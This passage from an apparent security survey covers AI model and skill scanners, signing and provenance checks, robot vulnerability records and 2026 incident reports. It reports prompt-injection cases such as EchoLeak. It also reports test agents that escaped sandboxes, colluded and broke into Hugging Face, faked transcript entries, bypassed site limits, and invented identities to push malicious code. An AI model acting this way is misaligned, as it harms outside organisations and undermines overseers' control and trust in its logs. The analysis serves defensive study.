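| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The false-alarm and miss rates exclude files that a scanner could not process, so a user who treats a failed scan as a pass is less safe than the last column suggests.

As with injection detectors, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections when attacks are rare. If a company scans 10,000 pickle files and 10 are malicious, the measured rates imply that DITTO would catch all 10 and raise about 70 false alarms, while PickleScan would raise about 2,900.

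DITTO's perfect detection rate is based on only 92 malicious files, in a benchmark that its own developers assembled. If those files were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3.2%. The result also depends on which language model acts as the judge. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 files with GPT-4.1-nano, but with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it missed none and raised no false alarms. With the standard model, it took an average of 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the other scanners.

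Restricted loaders instead import only functions on an approved list. This avoids guessing the publisher's intentions but also blocks some harmless models. Qin, Li and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 benign models.

Skills are harder to scan because much of their content is ordinary language. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared the three scanners on ClawHub: one based on a language model, one that inspects files without running them, and VirusTotal, which combines results from many security companies. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills that all three had judged, but all three flagged only 446.

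Two experts then judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The language-model scanner had flagged 61% of the skills that the experts thought needed human review, VirusTotal 25% and the file inspector 22%. The experts would still have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These percentages apply to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not hold for the whole registry. The experts flagged skills that raised a concern worth reviewing, which is a much lower bar than malware.

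*MalSkills* provides more direct evidence that malicious skills get past deployed scanners. Of the 400 malicious skills its reviewers confirmed, 262 were previously undisclosed and came from three registries that already scanned or moderated their skills. Running a skill in an isolated environment can expose behaviour that is not obvious from its text and code. Zenity (2026) found dozens of malicious skills this way, but a short run can also miss attacks, because some have dormant triggers, as in Liu and colleagues' sample.

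### One model from publisher to user

Scanners are meant to assess what a component will do, whereas signatures, pinned versions and records of origin help users establish which component they have and where it came from.

Suppose a company publishes a model that sorts customer complaints, and a bank wants to use it. The company downloads a base model from a hub, fine-tunes it on old complaints and saves the result in Safetensors. It calculates a hash of the finished files and signs the hash with a private key that only the company should hold:

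signature = sign(private key, hash of the model files)

The bank calculates the hash of the files it received, then uses the company's public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone altered a file on the hub or during the download, the check fails. If it passes, the bank knows that someone with the company's private key signed exactly these files.

The bank also needs to keep using the files it checked. A label such as "latest" can point to different files later, so the bank pins the model, meaning it records the exact version its software must load. Hugging Face recommends pinning to a commit hash, which identifies one saved state of a repository. A pin to a name or version number is weaker if the publisher can replace the files behind it.

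Build provenance records how the files were made. For this model, a signed record might list the training code, the hashes of the base model and dataset, the computer service that ran the training, and the hash of the result. The bank can check the record against its own rules, such as one requiring training to run on a service that individual employees could not alter.

An AI bill of materials lists the system's parts, including the base model, datasets and software libraries. The bank can search this list when someone discovers a problem in one of those parts.

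| Check | What the bank learns if it passes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A holder of the company's key signed these exact files | Someone stole the key, or the company signed a bad model |
| Pinned hash | The files are the ones the bank approved | The approved files were already bad |
| Build provenance | The recorded process and inputs produced these files | An input was poisoned, or the build service was compromised |
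| AI bill of materials | The publisher lists these parts | The list is incomplete, or a listed part is unsafe |

Suppose the base model contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning and makes the model mark any complaint containing a certain phrase as resolved. The company didn't notice the backdoor and signed the model in good faith. The signature is valid, the hash matches, the provenance is accurate and the bill of materials lists the right base model. Safetensors prevents the file from running code as it loads, but the backdoor is in the weights. The model therefore passes all the bank's checks and still discards complaints. Xiong and Zhang similarly describe signed provenance as certifying something narrow, and not safety.

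Once someone discovers the backdoor, the bank can search its bills of materials for the base model, then find and switch off every system built on it. Without these records, it might not know that the complaints model was affected.

Zenity's case shows how an attacker can exploit accurate records. The source code published for one of the two PyPI packages was harmless, but the automated publishing process fetched a file that the attacker had uploaded by hand and sent it to PyPI instead of building the package from that source. PyPI correctly confirmed through OpenID Connect which project's process was publishing, but this check did not cover whether the package matched the source code. A rule that accepts only packages built from the published source would have blocked this one, although an attacker could then put the malicious code in the source.

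Pinning would have helped some users of the altered Paperclip skills. Anyone who pinned the clean files before 11 July would have kept them, but anyone who first installed the skills on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version. The pin would also have covered only the setup document, which contained instructions for agents to download a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time. Users of a tool that runs on someone else's computer have no files to pin and have to rely on limits on what the tool can do and repeated checks of its behaviour.

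Bills of materials work only if publishers fill them in and users can connect them to warnings. Nguyen, Le and Babar found that existing records only partly linked flagged models to the code, packages and derivatives that used them. They propose pairing bills of materials with machine-readable security notices, so that a warning about one model reaches everyone who uses a derivative. Those warnings would have to be more accurate than many current flags. If a scanner wrongly flagged YOLO11, for example, the users of all 100 of its recorded derivatives would receive a false alarm.

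## Vulnerability records of robots and devices in use

The laboratory attacks described earlier deceive a robot's model with a sign, a patch or a carefully worded request. Researchers who inspect commercial robots mostly find simpler problems, such as a control page without a password. Many publish their findings, and several organisations collect the records.

### The Robotic Hacking Community database

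On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. VicOne, a car and robot security company, helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

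| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

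"Nearby" means within range of a connection such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws required the attacker to touch the hardware. The other 229 presumably require an intermediate level of access, such as a program already running on the machine. At most 255 of the 1,134 records concern robots specifically, so the first row mostly describes other products. The last row gives the group's judgement of what could happen, not a count of demonstrated attacks.

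For AI software, 90% of the records had a confirmed fix. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see a fix in the public code. A robot manufacturer can fix a flaw on its own servers without publishing anything, so the record may still show no fix.

### How a flaw enters a database

First, someone has to look for the flaw. The finder usually reports it privately to the manufacturer or a coordinating body, then publishes it after a waiting period. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier database open to public contributions, sets this period at 90 days. An authorised organisation may also give the flaw a CVE number, a public identifier that different databases can share. VicOne assigns these numbers for robots, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The CVE list itself holds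 little more than the number, a brief description and references, according to a forum discussion of *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*. Anyone counting fixes or physical dangers has to get that information elsewhere.

Researchers choose products they can buy and technologies they know, so the robots with vulnerability records are not a random sample. A robot that nobody has examined has no records, and a manufacturer that pays people to report flaws may accumulate more records than a careless competitor. Records also vary in scope. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers four Unitree models because they share firmware, while other entries cover one version of one product.

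Even a complete list of flaws would not show the risk to an average robot. Suppose one model sold 1,000 units and has nine recorded flaws, all of which attackers can exploit remotely, while another sold a million units and has one recorded flaw, which takes a screwdriver to exploit. Then 90% of the records concern remote attacks, but only about 0.1% of the robots have a known remote flaw.

Severity scores do not measure the likelihood of an attack. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists a flaw in Unitree's Go2 robot dog with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, but reports no known exploitation as of 24 October.

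The number of records may also rise without robots becoming less secure, because AI has made flaws easier to find. The security company IOActive (2026) describes tests in which an AI agent assessed consumer robots after receiving only each product's name and access to it.

### The Unitree humanoids

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. It exploits the Bluetooth service that connects a new robot to the owner's Wi-Fi. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) attributes the flaw to built-in encryption keys, a trivial check on who was connecting, and software that did not check the Wi-Fi details it received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could use those details to run commands and take complete control of the robot. The researchers warned in IEEE RAS's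 *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* that a compromised robot could then find and attack others nearby.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another attack through the same kind of Bluetooth service, on the G1 EDU. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes his report at length. The robot sent an encrypted copy of its secret key to any nearby device that requested it. This was unsafe because Unitree's servers would decrypt the key for anyone logged in to a Unitree account, not only the robot's owner. With the key, an attacker could reach the robot's Wi-Fi set-up code, where a memory error gave complete control of the computer that moves the robot. The attacker could then watch and listen through the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), or switch off its collision detection.

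Laflamme showed that one G1 could attack another, but tested this on only two robots in one room. In the simple model of spread used earlier for software agents, k would be the number of vulnerable robots that come within Bluetooth range. That number is zero in most homes and could be a dozen in a laboratory or warehouse.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its servers in July, before Laflamme published. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), his demonstration of spread no longer works, and an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Keys collected before the fix may therefore still work, unless Unitree has replaced them.

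Fixing the memory error required new firmware. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable, and The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version on 28 August. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked whether it does.

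### The Ghost Robotics Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. In July 2026 INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, which lists three high-severity flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app. Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio found the flaws.

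The first flaw, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), lets anyone connected to the robot's own Wi-Fi network open the administration page without logging in, then watch the cameras, steer the robot and manage its sensors. The available commands include the emergency stop. The second, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12990* (2026), lets someone with a modified app join the operator's session unnoticed. The third arises because the robot and the app do not verify each other's messages cryptographically. An attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), and can also prevent the operator from regaining control, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

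INCIBE scores all three as attacks from an adjacent network, so a distant attacker could not normally use them directly. They fit the "over a network or from nearby" category in the Robotic Hacking Community's analysis. Whether they also belong among the 167 robot flaws depends on whether that count includes flaws reached through a robot's own Wi-Fi.

INCIBE's advisory gives no fix: "No solution has been reported at this time." Operators can restrict who joins the robot's Wi-Fi, but anyone who joins still does not have to log in. The advisory was INCIBE's second on the robot in less than a year. The first, under the same title (2025), described one critical and two high-severity flaws in an earlier version.

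### Shark robot vacuums

A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and extracted the digital certificate it uses to prove its identity to Amazon's cloud service. The certificate worked as intended, but its permissions were too broad. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send and receive messages for any Shark device in the same Amazon region.

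An attacker therefore needed physical access to only one vacuum, which could be their own. With its certificate they could run commands on other people's vacuums. This exposed live camera feeds, maps of homes and unencrypted Wi-Fi passwords, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. tokay0 took control only of a second vacuum that he had bought. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that he also saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers while monitoring one region for 24 hours, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. These numbers indicate how many vacuums may have been exposed. There is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

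tokay0 reported the flaw to the manufacturer, SharkNinja, on 1 March 2026. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026) says the company acknowledged the report that month but had not fixed the flaw when he published it on 13 July. The fix followed on 20 July, 141 days after the report and a week after publication. SharkNinja made the change in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install. It told Vacuum Wars, for its *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026), that it had "completely addressed" the flaw.

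Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had accidentally found a similar mistake while trying to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller. Fortune (2026) reports that DJI's servers accepted the token for his own vacuum as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries.

### Common causes and the controls that address them

| Cause | Where it appeared | Control that would have blocked the attack |
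|---|---|---|
| Shared keys | Unitree in 2025 | A different key for each robot, which only its owner can obtain |
| Missing ownership check | Unitree in 2026, Shark, DJI | A server that checks who owns a robot before it releases a key or forwards a command |
| Open wireless set-up | Unitree in 2025 and 2026 | A set-up mode that opens only briefly, after someone presses a button on the robot |
| Control without a login | Vision 60 | A login for the administration page and for every app session |
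| Unprotected messages | Vision 60 | Encrypted messages that the robot and the app both verify |

Some of these controls depend on others. By 2026 an attacker needed the target robot's own key to take over a G1, but this gave little protection while Unitree's servers would decrypt that key for strangers. A set-up button would have blocked both Bluetooth attacks, including the spread from robot to robot, despite the server flaw. It would not have fixed the unsafe handling of Wi-Fi details, which someone with legitimate access to the set-up service could still exploit.

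Exposed keys can also compromise the updates meant to repair a robot. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* describes Unitree firmware updates whose encryption depended on key material that an attacker could obtain. The attacker could then alter an update, and the robot would still trust it. Signing the updates would prevent this.

### Who has to repair a robot?

Manufacturers have not always accepted responsibility for fixing flaws. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness*, a forum post about robot security, quotes unnamed manufacturers at a 2018 robotics conference. One knew its robots had reported flaws and left "solving those up to the end user". Another said it had no flaws.

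Owners could not have made the main repairs in any of these cases. A Shark owner cannot change the permissions in SharkNinja's cloud account, and a university with a G1 cannot easily rewrite its firmware. Owners can disconnect the robot or keep it on a separate network, but a separate home network would not have stopped the Shark attack, because the attack's commands arrived through the manufacturer's cloud service.

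The location of a flaw also affects how quickly a repair reaches owners. A change on a server protects every connected robot at once, while new firmware protects only the robots on which it is installed. Owners who rely on firmware updates need to know which version is safe, and G1 owners did not know this when Laflamme published. Vision 60 operators have an advisory but no repair date. Manufacturers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating how long they will support each model and publishing the first safe version for every flaw.

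### Attacks on the AI models themselves

None of the attacks on the Unitree, Vision 60 or Shark robots required deceiving an AI model. A G1 that ignored every misleading sign and refused every harmful request would have been just as easy to take over. Academic research focuses more on attacks on perception, which far outnumber attacks on robot software and networks in Liu and colleagues' review.

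A conventional software attack can also lead to an attack on a robot's AI models. Laflamme found a separate route into the G1 through its AI chatbot service, which did not properly check the names of uploaded files. The flaw was in ordinary file handling and did not involve the chatbot's model. Laflamme points out that an attacker with complete control of the robot can also replace its image-recognition models or add backdoors to them. An intruder could therefore install a backdoor without access to the supply chain, and it might remain after the owner fixed the original vulnerability. Owners who find signs of an intrusion should reinstall the models as well as the firmware.

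The lack of attacks on models in these cases is weak evidence that robots' models resist such attacks. Vulnerability records are suited to flaws that a manufacturer can fix in a particular version, such as a missing login. A model's tendency to follow instructions on signs may vary with the wording and the lighting, and may have no single fix to record. Many robots on sale also lack a model that could be attacked in this way. VicOne's chief executive says that many robots in public demonstrations are operated by remote control.

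His company demonstrated an attack on a robot dog in Taiwan, described in iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026). The dog was supposed to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman, but it raised its fists when a researcher held a flyer with words about combat in front of the picture. The dog's model had learned to respond to particular pictures, so the demonstration does not establish a flaw in a commercial robot. VicOne's disclosure policy covers perception and decision-making as well as ordinary software, so the same weakness in a commercial robot could receive a CVE number.

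## Incident reports

An incident report can show how several weaknesses combined in a real event and what damage followed, which a vulnerability record can't. Incident reports are comparable when they all record which boundary failed first, what authority the agent or component had, how far the problem spread, how someone noticed it, and what the owners fixed.

The word "incident" covers events of very different seriousness. In some, harm is confirmed because an attacker or an agent has entered a system or taken data without the owner's permission. In others, researchers have only shown, using their own accounts, that an attack would work. Several of the best-documented cases of 2026 began as tests and ended in break-ins at companies not involved in the tests.

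### Three attacks from 2025

OWASP illustrates its agentic list with real cases, including EchoLeak, Amazon Q and the GitHub MCP exploit.

| | EchoLeak | Amazon Q | GitHub MCP exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First boundary to fail | Email to the model's input | Public code contributions to the official release | A stranger's bug report to the model's input |
| Authority held | Reading the user's mail, files and chats | Running commands with the developer's permissions | Reading private code and writing to public pages |
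| Spread | Whatever the assistant could retrieve for that user | A release offered to every user of the product | From private to public code stores, in a demonstration |
| How it came to light | Aim Security found it and told Microsoft | Outside researchers alerted Amazon | Invariant Labs found it |
| Repair | Microsoft changed its servers | Amazon withdrew the release and cancelled credentials | Narrower permissions for each session |
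| Kind of case | Demonstrated flaw | Real tampering, no known damage | Demonstrated flaw |

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and documents. A hostile email could make Copilot leak private material when the user later asked it an ordinary question. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

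The GitHub case was much the same. A developer asked an agent to review the bug reports on a public project, and one report contained instructions to copy private data into public view. GitHub's MCP server worked as designed, so there was no simple coding error to correct. Both agents had all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining. If the GitHub agent had been able to access only the public project, it would have had no private data to reveal.

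In July 2025, an outsider added text to an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant. The text contained instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said the instructions did not run because the attacker had written them incorrectly, so the case is poor evidence that any of Amazon's defences worked.

### Packages and models in 2026

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library that many agents use to call models from different companies. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran when building releases, which gave them the credentials to publish. The malicious code collected passwords and cloud keys, using the permissions of whoever installed the library. A developer noticed it because a programming mistake in the malware exhausted his computer's memory. Python's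 package index blocked the two versions within hours. Anyone who had installed one of them had to replace every secret on the machine, but users who had pinned an earlier version were safe.

On 24 November, an AI agent published malicious models on Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by JFrog, a company that sells software supply-chain security. A new account uploaded a credential-stealing program disguised as a small Llama model. The upload did not require breaching any security boundary, because anyone can publish on the hub. The program could run with the permissions of any user who allowed the model's attached code to run.

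Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it. It sent the stolen data back to Hugging Face, where JFrog could see that the program's author was an agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4. The data also included the agent's own access key and a database password. Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. This one contained no weights, but Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. The attempt was genuine, but JFrog found no sign that the program had sent back data from a real victim, and no harm to others was confirmed.

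Three days later, the security company malspark reported five malicious models in the GGUF format. A GGUF file holds no code that runs as the model loads, but it does contain a template, a short script that the user's software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the templates in three of the models contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a program, which worked only if the agent had permission to run commands. The other two models had a Windows remote-control program hidden in the file, and an update on 26 November added text meant to start it.

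malspark's headline counts more than 2,400 victims, but the figure behind it is 2,428 downloads. One person may download a model several times, and some may never run it. The two models with the hidden program account for 1,946 of the downloads, and any copy from before 26 November lacked the text that was meant to activate it. malspark found the models by scanning all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, and they were still online on the day it published.

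### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious agent incident on record had no outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off safeguards that normally block such work to measure what the models could do. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no approved way to contact the others.

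The agents had permission to install software packages, which they got from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted itself. All the agents shared Artifactory, and it could reach the internet to fetch new packages. Keeping the agents separate from one another and from the internet therefore depended on Artifactory, and both boundaries failed there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents could leave messages for one another using little more than their permission to install packages, but to reach the internet they exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory.

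METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

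At Hugging Face, the first boundary to fail was the one between user-uploaded datasets and the servers that process them. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded malicious datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run commands. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, the agents then ran code on 41 servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours.

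The incident caused confirmed harm, although the agents took little customer data. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which covers about 17,600 recovered actions. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in July that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them to relay traffic or store data.

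### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, did not name a culprit because the company did not yet know who was responsible. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident, which also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from being sent to an outside provider.

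OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, which its technical report sets out:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert showed agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
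| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and responders found that agents had administrator access | OpenAI took the service offline, removed credentials and blocked the known flaw |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

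The agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems triggered the last alert six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's lack of awareness among the main findings. The connection became clear when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them.

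The repair of 5 July also shows the danger of fixing only the flaw that responders have found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service. After 20 July, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment, blocked the evaluation and shut down the main model involved. Hugging Face closed the two routes through its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

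### Why the agents attacked, and how far to trust the record

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they assumed that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

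Flawed tasks gave the agents a reason to keep searching. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some of the 198 were impossible to solve as intended. A test designer can remove impossible tasks or give agents an approved way to stop, though neither measure would have fixed the flaws in Artifactory.

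METR's investigation is unusually detailed, but OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigation covered only seven questions agreed by the two sides, although six of them closely followed ones METR had proposed earlier. The three investigators spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover the strength of OpenAI's safeguards.

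The records may also be wrong in places. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The faked entries it noticed were small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different logs, but investigators should still compare an agent's transcript with network and server records that the agent could not alter.

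OpenAI also reports that its ordinary product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the standard instructions and software for Codex, its coding agent, cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI ran these experiments knowing how this attack had happened, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would work against future attacks.

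The case has features of both an attack and an accident. The agents searched for weaknesses and exploited them as an intruder would, but no person intended the intrusion. Schneier compares it to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law.

### Tests that were connected to the internet by mistake

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to disclose similar events. In four security tests built by the same outside partner, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems without having to break out of the test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

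Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes two of the break-ins. In one, a security company automatically installed new Python packages to scan them for malware, and a package containing Claude's code stole credentials from the company's system and then reached further systems. A scanner that runs unknown packages needs a sandbox with no real credentials in it, or the scan can give an attacker access. In the other, a research model could not find its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 real ones and compromised one company's application. At one point it identified the cloud account it was in as unrelated and stopped.

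Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching old transcripts, so nobody had noticed them while they were happening. Its later repairs aim to catch such incidents in time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

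In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. The models were using live websites, and most of the boundaries they crossed were restrictions on what a visitor or a tool was supposed to do. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and bypassed limits in its own page-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

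Anthropic judged the impact minimal, told the agencies and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This change does not cover the company's everyday use of Claude, where some of the cases arose. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot check how serious each case was.

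### The attempt to plant code in an open-source project

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that a Claude model had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI's *Incident Report* supports that description with some qualifications. AISI had run one security exercise 122 times with seven models, and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

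That agent proposed a code change to the project, then invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also left notes inviting other agents to reuse its accounts, and agents in later runs found and used them.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so this was not an escape. The project's review of outside contributions kept the code out because the maintainer recognised it as malicious and refused it. The same kind of review had failed in the Amazon Q case. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

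AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. The team stopped every run within about an hour. AISI is now restricting internet access in such exercises and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that each task can be solved as intended, because some agents had received faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible.

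### Did most incidents run through the supply chain?

The claim that most agent incidents in 2026 came through the software supply chain benefits companies that sell supply-chain security, such as JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog used the flaws that OpenAI's models had found in its product to argue for rapid repair across the supply chain. This commercial interest is a reason to check how the incidents were counted, though it does not make the claim false.

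| Case in 2026 | Outcome | Did a tampered component carry the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Malicious code reached users | Yes |
| Copied Paperclip skills | Malicious instructions reached users; losses unknown | Yes |
| The ARTEX agent's models | No known victim except the agent itself | Yes |
| Malicious GGUF models | 2,428 downloads; infections unknown | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Confirmed harm | Partly: malicious datasets opened Hugging Face's servers, but not OpenAI's sandbox |
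| Anthropic's four security tests | Confirmed harm | In at least one of the four |
| Anthropic's October cases | Minimal impact | Apparently not |
| AISI's exercise | No known harm | An agent tried to plant one and failed |

On a strict count, four of the eight cases qualify. The total rises to seven if it includes every case in which a component played some part or an agent tried to plant one. All four cases in the strict count were attacks by outsiders. In the cases where agents crossed boundaries on their own, excessive network access and shared services mattered at least as much as components.

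Even the strict count probably overstates the supply chain's share, because outsiders can find supply-chain attacks more easily than other kinds. Anyone can scan a public registry, as malspark did, while an email that hijacks one firm's agent stays in a private mailbox. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports hundreds of malicious entries on two sites. If each entry counted as an incident, supply-chain attacks would outnumber the others, but the count wouldn't show that anyone had been harmed.

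### Rates, silence and failed attacks

Case reports rarely include the number of occasions when nothing went wrong, so they usually can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic's search is a partial exception. It first looked at about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After a fourth came to light, it scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious, or one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts came from tasks that offered little opportunity for such an incident. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a customer's agent will cause one.

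AISI reported the unauthorised actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates also need careful interpretation because the runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and because all the runs were variations of one exercise with the usual filters off.

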